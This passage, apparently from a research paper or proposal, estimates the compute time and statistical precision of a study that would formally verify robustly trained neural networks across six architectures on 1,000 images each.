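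Such a study would be practical. Suppose it covered six architectures with five robustly trained networks each, and verified each network on the same 1,000 random images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Even at the highest timeout rate in Kaulen's tests, 14.33%, the timeouts would take about 40 hours per network. That is 1,200 hours for all 30 networks, or 50 days on one machine, and the work splits easily across several. The ordinary networks would add training time but need no verification. With only 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. Testing every network on the same images would cancel part of that error, but detecting differences of less than a point would probably require the full test set.
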